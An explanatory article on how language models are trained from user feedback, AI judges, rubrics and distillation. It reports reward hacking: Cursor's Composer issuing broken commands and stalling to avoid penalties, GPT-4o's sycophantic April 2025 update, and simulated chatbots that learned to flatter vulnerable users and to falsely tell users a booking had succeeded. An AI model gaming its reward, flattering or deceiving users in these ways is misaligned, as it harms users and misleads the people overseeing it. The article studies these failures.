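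In the chats that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, more than half of users' later turns contained feedback, but it was mostly negative and praise was rare. Some of the praise would be harmful to train on. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model past its safety rules, and users encouraged it when it complied. Meta's classifier had a related fault. It sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

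Signals that every user leaves avoid part of the selection problem, but collecting them can be more intrusive. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked while reading answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

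### Learning from accepted code

Developers have strong practical reasons to use user feedback. It is abundant, comes from real tasks, and is on-policy, meaning it concerns answers from the current model or a very recent version.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has all three advantages. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

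0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the highest reward by making only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The training method needs output from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version to users and collects their reactions within two hours, then trains again.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same traffic, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the gain came from showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want. That is useful in a tool that interrupts people as they type, but it doesn't mean that the accepted code was better.

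By 2026 Cursor was applying a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. The signals included whether Composer's edits stayed in the user's code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied reply. An edit that stays is better evidence than a key press because the user has had time to run the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a test in which edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains were modest, but Cursor can produce a new version every five hours.

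The way a developer records behaviour can also introduce selection effects. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, since those attempts were never penalised. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

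### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A programmer can test a model's code by running it. But when users ask for advice on a decision such as whether to leave a job, they may not know for months whether the advice was good, so their ratings mostly reflect how they felt about the answer.

Meta's experiment is a mild example. Han and colleagues ran an A/B test, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the model. The version trained hardest on the heart reward got 28% more hearts than the one trained without it, or about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages if the starting rate was near 0.1%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much training on hearts made the model repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which is a clear case of reward hacking. Helpfulness and safety scores also fell somewhat.

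OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had introduced an extra reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. According to that account, this reward and other changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

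OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering answer by two points. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training now rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

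The tests missed the problem partly because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The model did well on general tests of behaviour and in the A/B test, but the A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that has learned to please users should do well on those measures, so the test couldn't provide an independent check on a reward made from thumbs ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

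On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for users and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage that reward caused.

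### Learning whom to please

The GPT-4o update's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it. A model that flattered only the people who respond to flattery would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). One language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers then used KTO to train another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the cycle several times.

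In the therapy conversations, some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the trained model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could please both groups because it could tell them apart, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%. This is less likely to happen with paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

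The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data to the training data, even up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In a task where the booking tool always failed, the chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but instead talked users out of making the trip, which a filter is less likely to catch.

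The researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation, so the 2% figure doesn't estimate how many real people are vulnerable. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify vulnerable users if they exist and leave recognisable clues. Williams and colleagues didn't repeat it with real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

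### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which covers conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Examples include a chatbot confirming that someone's colleagues are spying on them, or writing every message that a person sends to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 cases daily.

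The researchers then classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations in the same way. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average where they had acted on advice or accepted a judgement against their own values, partly because the researchers identified such cases by expressions of regret. Users can give a poor rating when they notice an error, but they may approve of a false story if they have come to believe it.

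The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A user might also have liked the warmth of a reply without wanting to be misled. Claude classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its labels came within one step of a human's, but the scale had only four steps. The study is therefore better evidence against training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than it is evidence that people want to be disempowered.

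Anthropic's preference model, its term for a reward model, gave different results from the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts meant to provoke disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for a high score, but it didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model hadn't fully picked up users' apparent tilt towards such answers, but it didn't select against them either.

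### Project Lily and the privacy of feedback

Developers can use real requests without relying on users' approval by having annotators judge the answers. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to do this (Cox, 2026). A contractor reads a real ChatGPT prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several answers. Internal documents seen by 404 Media show that one aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The prompt and the judgement therefore come from different people, and the user may not know that a contractor is involved.

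The contractors don't see usernames, but above some prompts they see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for before, which may include where in the world the person lives. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details, but acknowledges that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. A chat about a rare illness in a small town may identify someone without containing a name. Contractors have instructions to escalate any personal information they find.

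Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor reading them. OpenAI's policy *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, allows the company to train on chats from its consumer products unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

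Removing names may not settle the legal question in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. Constantin, a journalist, interprets the ruling to mean that OpenAI had this duty from the moment it collected a chat. In the United States, two users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that OpenAI had misled them about outsiders reviewing their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another proposed class action followed in October, alleging that OpenAI had trained on children's chats without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

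Better privacy can make the feedback harder to audit. If every rating carries a stable code for the person who gave it, a developer can check whether a few thousand people supplied most of the approval for a new behaviour, spot someone deliberately rewarding harmful answers, and find a user's old ratings if that user withdraws consent. But the same code also links a person's chats about health, work and family, which together may reveal who the person is even if each chat seems anonymous.

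Sharma and colleagues faced both sides of this difficulty. They didn't follow people from one chat to the next, so they couldn't see whether someone who was pleased with advice in one chat regretted it in another. To study how the problem had changed over a year, they had to use rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time. It keeps rated conversations for longer, but they come only from the small, untypical group of people who press the rating buttons.

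## How do models supply feedback, and how does it compare with human feedback?

A language model can judge thousands of answers within hours, so a developer that uses AI feedback doesn't have to wait for a vendor's weekly batch or for users to press a feedback button. The developer still has to tell the model what to look for. Anthropic's Constitutional AI shows how much of the work this leaves to people.

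### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Annotators had rewarded an earlier Anthropic chatbot for evasive answers to such requests, so it had learned to give them, and it sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers also wanted to state the aims of training in a form that people could read, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. They wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and called them a constitution. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

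The first stage turns the principles into demonstrations.

1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. When the prompt asks for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app.
2. They pick a principle at random and tell the same model to criticise its answer in that light. The critique points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
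3. They tell the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and the revision until they have four revisions for each prompt, drawing a new principle each time.
5. They fine-tune a base model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The second stage produces preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, labelled A and B. The researchers read off the probability it gives to "A" and to "B" as the next token and rescale the two to add up to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.7 for A, where an annotator would usually just pick one. The reward model learns from the soft label q by minimising

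loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d),

where d is the score of A minus the score of B. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = q, so a label of 0.7 asks for a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. From here on, training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its reasoning usually ended firmly in favor of one response, so its soft labels came out close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a lead of 4.6 points, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the lead at 0.41 points. They chose this range after trying several and looking at how the models behaved.

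That was one of many human decisions. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest after seeing examples. People also wrote the sample critiques and comparisons that showed the models what to do. When the trained model became too accusatory, the researchers reworded the principles. They called their choice of principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should redo it. AI feedback covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons, which made up 43% of its data.

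Paid workers also tested the models in conversation, and judged the constitutional model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. But these testers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The annotators who produced the older labels had no such rule, and had probably taught the comparison model to be evasive, which the testers then marked down. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI feedback and how much from better instructions.

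After too much training, the constitutional model also added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

Lambert notes that Anthropic still uses a constitution, although its methods have changed substantially since the early Claude models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is a similar document. A developer could generate training signals from any such document as Bai and colleagues did, by having a model revise answers to fit a passage or choose the answer that fits it better. But publishing the document wouldn't show outsiders how the model had interpreted the passage in a particular case.

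### Rubric rewards

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, whereas a rubric can list what the answer to one particular prompt should contain. An expert or a model writes the criteria, and a judge, meaning a language model that grades outputs, decides whether an answer meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the verdicts as a weighted average:

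reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion that a program can check, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

In the earlier example of the email about the unreturned deposit, suppose that an expert has replaced the faulty line about the legal deadline, and that answer A, which doesn't mention the law, is slightly too long.

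| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for payment by a certain date | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids citing a legal deadline when the place is unknown | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.9 / 2.2 = **0.86** | 1.3 / 2.2 = **0.59** |

If the second criterion rewarded citing a deadline, as in the original rubric, A would get 0.45 and B would get 1, so one bad criterion is enough to reverse the result. A short email that mentions no deadline but doesn't ask for the money would also score too well, getting 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, which is nearly as much as B. Some rubrics deal with this by marking certain criteria as hard rules that an answer must meet.

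Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The weighted average makes it easier to see why an answer scored well, but they found that its fixed weights could be brittle.

Their main experiment used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones, with 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Both models could see a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The best rubric method beat a judge that gave a 1–10 rating without a rubric. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond,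 a multiple-choice science test.

The researchers used HealthBench's rubrics to compare human-written and model-written criteria directly. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
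| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because HealthBench uses rubrics from the same source, yet they did no better than the model-written ones based on reference answers. GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gains on HealthBench may come from learning to write what that judge scores highly. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem. Weighting the criteria by importance seems to have mattered little. In a separate set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

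A model that writes a rubric can also pass on an error in the prompt. One chemistry question in the dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word, includes an "Important" criterion for explaining what immulcifiers do, and gives no credit for pointing out that they don't exist.

### Human-written and model-written criteria

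*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between the two kinds of rubric. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. They looked for demanding prompts, for pairs where the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, and for cases where a good conclusion could obscure faulty reasoning. Two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The same judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric of their own and with the human one.

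| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. More computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt.

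The judges' rubrics often missed requirements that the prompt only implied. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that had assumed 3%. The five rubric-writing methods in the study recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion. Unmatched criteria aren't necessarily wrong, but they reduce the weight of the ones that matter.

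This is consistent with the results of Gunjal and colleagues, whose best model-written rubrics drew on reference answers that the judges in RubricBench didn't have. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, too, model-written rubrics did worse than the physicians' without reference answers, though only by 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also chose their pairs to be misleading, so their gap is larger than it would be on ordinary data. In practice, then, a model can write a useful rubric if someone first supplies the knowledge behind it.

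That knowledge can also come from human preferences. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models tend to describe a good answer in general terms, such as clear and complete, rather than giving the criteria needed to separate two similar answers. Their system has a model identify what distinguishes the answers in a pair from HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which people chose the better answer. It stores these criteria in a bank and learns which ones predict people's choices. It then finds pairs that it still gets wrong or nearly wrong, has a model write more answers that are tempting but inferior, and adds criteria to catch them. For a new prompt, it selects six criteria before seeing any answers.

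With the open model GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the learned criteria raised accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics. The gap was larger on safety questions, where the learned criteria reached 83.8% and the human ones 92.5%. No person wrote the learned criteria, but more than 36,000 human preferences determined which ones were kept. RubricBench also takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, but the system may still have learned the tastes of the annotators whose choices it had to predict.

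*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no human preference labels. It chooses and refines criteria by checking how many sample answers pass each one. On five benchmarks, the resulting scores were 9% closer to those from experts' rubrics than the best competing method's scores were.

Experts still contribute knowledge of unusual cases. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics for web and software tasks between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for rubrics written by experts. The model-written rubrics sometimes overlooked practical obstacles, such as a website's limit on how often a program can send requests. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, found that rubrics became stricter after people revised them. A policy can earn full marks on a rubric that is too lenient without learning the behaviour the developer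 wanted.

### Cost and results compared with human preferences

The main attraction of AI feedback is its price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Grading against a rubric can be cheap too. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a Gemini judge for a small training run. The run appears to have produced 12,800 answers, each checked against around seven criteria, so grading an answer cost about a tenth of a cent. The $12 doesn't include the work of the experts who wrote the criteria.

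The best-known comparison of results is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which trained one set of models on human preferences and another on preferences from Google's PaLM 2 (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback). People then judged the trained models, so the evaluation didn't rely on the model that had supplied the feedback.

| Test | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
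|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to those of the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to that of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people had no clear preference between the two sets. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds together worked no better than training on human feedback alone. The result was important at the time, but it covers only short summaries and simple conversations. People can judge these by reading them, but often can't judge a long program or a medical opinion that way.

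The same study found that a judge also has the advantage of keeping feedback current as the policy changes. Older preferences go out of date, and annotators can't keep up with the thousands of new answers the policy writes at every step. When Lee and colleagues had a small judge rate each new answer directly, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained in the usual way with a judge of the same size.

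By 2024, AI preferences matched a person's choices about as often as another person's did, at least for everyday requests. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), human labels matched each other on 70.1% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and matched ChatGPT's on 72%. For summaries, human labels matched each other more often (69%) than they matched ChatGPT's (63%). The researchers paid $100 for about 50,000 AI comparisons and $720 for 2,000 human ones, or $0.002 and $0.36 each.

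When a question has a right answer, a model judge's accuracy matters more than its agreement with people. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that a judge's preferences were significantly less accurate on problem-solving tasks than on open questions. Overall accuracy rose by 9.75%, mainly because the judge was made to work through mathematics and multiple-choice questions in several stages.

### Position, length and a judge's own outputs

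Some of a judge's mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a judge may prefer whichever answer comes first, which Lee and colleagues found especially in smaller models. They had the judge score each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and averaged the scores. Suppose a judge gives two equally good answers 0.7 and 0.3 because of their order. When the order is reversed, they get 0.3 and 0.7, so each averages 0.5. The correction doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it works because a developer can change the order without changing the answers.

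Length and formatting are harder to deal with because they are part of the answer, and a longer answer may actually be better. In RubricBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 without a rubric chose the better answer only 38.8% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the judge must have been responding to features that favored the worse answer. RubricBench deliberately includes many pairs with such features, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate on normal data, but it does mean that asking the same judge again would not help.

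Even a good rubric doesn't fully prevent this. With human criteria, the judges in RubricBench levelled off at around 85%. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Programs can replace some of a model judge's verdicts. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that each score answers on a measurable feature, such as whether the answer stays on topic. For each dataset, they took a combined vote of fewer than 20 of the programs. This vote chose the better answer 78% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 86% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. Anyone can read a program and remove a line that rewards length, but the programs were only about as resistant to misleading features as a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

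Model judges also tend to prefer their own outputs. This bias can distort training when the same model writes and grades the answers, and removing the model's name from the answers doesn't solve the problem because the style remains.

### Preference leakage

A judge model may favour another model that was trained on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect, which gives the paper its title. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, then compared these student models two at a time, with the teacher models as judges.

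Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j judges. For students i and j, the leakage score is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)],

where A(i) is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and A(j) is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). The score is zero if both judges see the two students in the same way, and positive if each favours its own. If a student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 24% means that its own teacher lets it win 62% of the time and the other teacher only 38%.

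With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. Both scores were somewhat higher with a larger base model of 14 billion parameters. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both base models. Neither judge may have been biased, but the formula would also give a score near zero if they shared the same preferences.

The effect also appears when the judge is only related to the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. With older models from the same families as judges, it fell to 2.8%. The score was much higher when the first students served as intermediate models. Li and colleagues trained new students on their text and measured 19.3%, or 22.3% with different prompts. A developer that checked only which model had written its training data would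 miss this indirect connection.

The judges didn't seem able to identify their own students' answers, doing no better than chance when asked directly. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had clearly left traces in the answers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting instead cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer.

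Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce a judge's bias toward related students. Using answers that people had already compared, they measured how much more often the judge was wrong in favour of a related student than against it. A warning in the prompt to be fair didn't reduce this difference, which was 17.8 points before and 18.3 after. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. Outside such a test, a developer would have to know which models are related before making the adjustment, and most companies don't disclose their training data.

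Students trained on demonstrations had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students trained on their teachers' preferences between answers. AI preferences may therefore pass on much less of a judge's taste than AI-written answers do, although this was a single experiment whose students were all built on one small model from 2023. The main experiment also had no human labels, so it measured how far the judges disagreed in favour of their own students, but not which judge was right.

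Li and colleagues studied this bias in evaluation. It could be more harmful in training, because a policy rewarded by a judge can move towards the style that the judge favours. The change would then look like progress in a test that uses a related judge.

### Are judges valid, and are people?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Researchers usually justify a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores, but the two may not measure the same thing. For SummEval, a popular collection of rated summaries, people originally rated fluency, defined as whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5, with five summaries in view at once. Later studies that tested judges on SummEval changed the question. One used a 3-point scale and added word choice and spelling, and another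 didn't define fluency. Judges also tend to use their own definition of a criterion when the prompt defines it differently.

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human labels fail some of the same tests. Chehbouni and colleagues provide much of the evidence, citing a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement on what the criteria meant. If people can't apply a standard consistently, it is unfair to reject an AI judge for disagreeing with them.

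The reply is a good reason not to single out AI feedback, but it doesn't show that AI judges are valid. If the human scores are a poor measure of quality, matching them proves little. ChatGPT's 72% agreement with human labels could be partly because both ChatGPT and the annotators favour long, confident answers. Results that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as the multiple-choice results of Gunjal and colleagues, are stronger evidence.

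Human and model errors also combine differently. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. This understates human bias, since people share biases too. But a vendor's annotators are at least different people, whereas a single model judge can repeat one mistake across a whole dataset.

### Dividing the work between people and models

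Human and AI feedback have different strengths, so a developer can use people only where they add most. Early studies suggested that AI feedback could replace human preferences entirely, especially for chat. According to Lambert, later work found that on broader tests, including reasoning, the best mix uses people for the hard examples and a model for most of the rest. He cites *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) as one of the main studies. No one has yet worked out the right balance across all kinds of task.

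A developer who divides the work this way has to identify the hard examples before anyone has labelled them. One method is to look for disagreement. The system that Huang and colleagues built passes a pair to a language model when its programs disagree or are unsure. With one small model as the judge, the combination was 5.0% more accurate than the judge alone and 2.9 times as fast. A developer could pass uncertain pairs to a person in the same way.

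Another method uses the reward model's errors to decide which preference pairs to collect next. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models guided by these human choices label a much larger set. The team finds the errors by testing the current reward model on the verified pairs. The first stage produced about a million pairs this way. Each human label therefore serves as training data, as a guide for the models and as a test.

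Selecting which answers an expert critiques doesn't always help. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write stories and a larger one to plan research experiments. A cheap grader provided the rewards, and an expert whose feedback was scarce wrote detailed critiques of some answers to improve the grader. They tried picking the answers on which the grader's own scores varied most, or on which it differed most from the expert. Neither method produced a better grader than picking at random. In these tests, the critiques went into the grader's prompt, which had room for only five or ten at a time.

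Updating the grader made a much bigger difference. With a fixed grader, the story-writing model improved only 8% as much as it did when the expert scored every answer. The grader's scores kept rising after the expert's had begun to fall, a typical case of reward hacking. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader on fresh critiques every few hundred steps, the model achieved the full improvement with a third as many expert judgements. The research-planning model needed only a tenth as many. A grader that learned from the expert's scores without the written reasons was much easier to exploit.

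These experiments used a stronger Claude model in place of a human expert. The model could write thousands of long critiques. A human specialist writing that many would get tired and would need to be paid for each one.

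## What does a model inherit from the model that taught it?

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's text or probabilities. This gives the teacher a more direct influence than a model that judges answers, which affects the policy only through its verdicts. Developers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models and, increasingly, to combine several models into one.

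### Three forms of distillation

In the simplest case, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the developer fine-tunes the student on the answers, just as it would on answers written by people. This requires only the teacher's text, so a company can use a competitor's model as the teacher.

A developer that can run the teacher itself can also use its probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "My favourite animal is the", and the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "owl" 0.1. A written answer would contain only one of these words. A student that matches the probabilities learns about all three, and about every other token in the vocabulary. The usual loss at each position is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

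KL(π_T ‖ π_θ) = Σ π_T(v) log(π_T(v) / π_θ(v)).

Here π_T is the teacher's probability, π_θ is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens v.

In both forms the student usually trains on text that the teacher wrote, but when it is used, it has to continue text it wrote itself. One odd word can lead to a situation it never saw in training, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Lambert illustrates this with a result from imitation learning. If the student goes wrong with a small probability ε at each step, its total error over L steps can grow in proportion to εL², whereas it grows only in proportion to εL if the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. The result applies to language models only by analogy, because a token is rarely just right or wrong.

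On-policy distillation applies the same idea. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Training minimises the average, over many prompts and answers, of

Σ_t [log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything the student wrote before it. In effect, each token earns a reward of log π_T − log π_θ. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the reward is −1.39. Nobody has to know whether the answer is correct.

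This objective reverses the two distributions in the KL divergence. A student trained to match probabilities on the teacher's text has to cover everything the teacher might write. With the reversed version, the student loses reward only for text it writes itself, so it can learn to produce only some of the teacher's likely answers.

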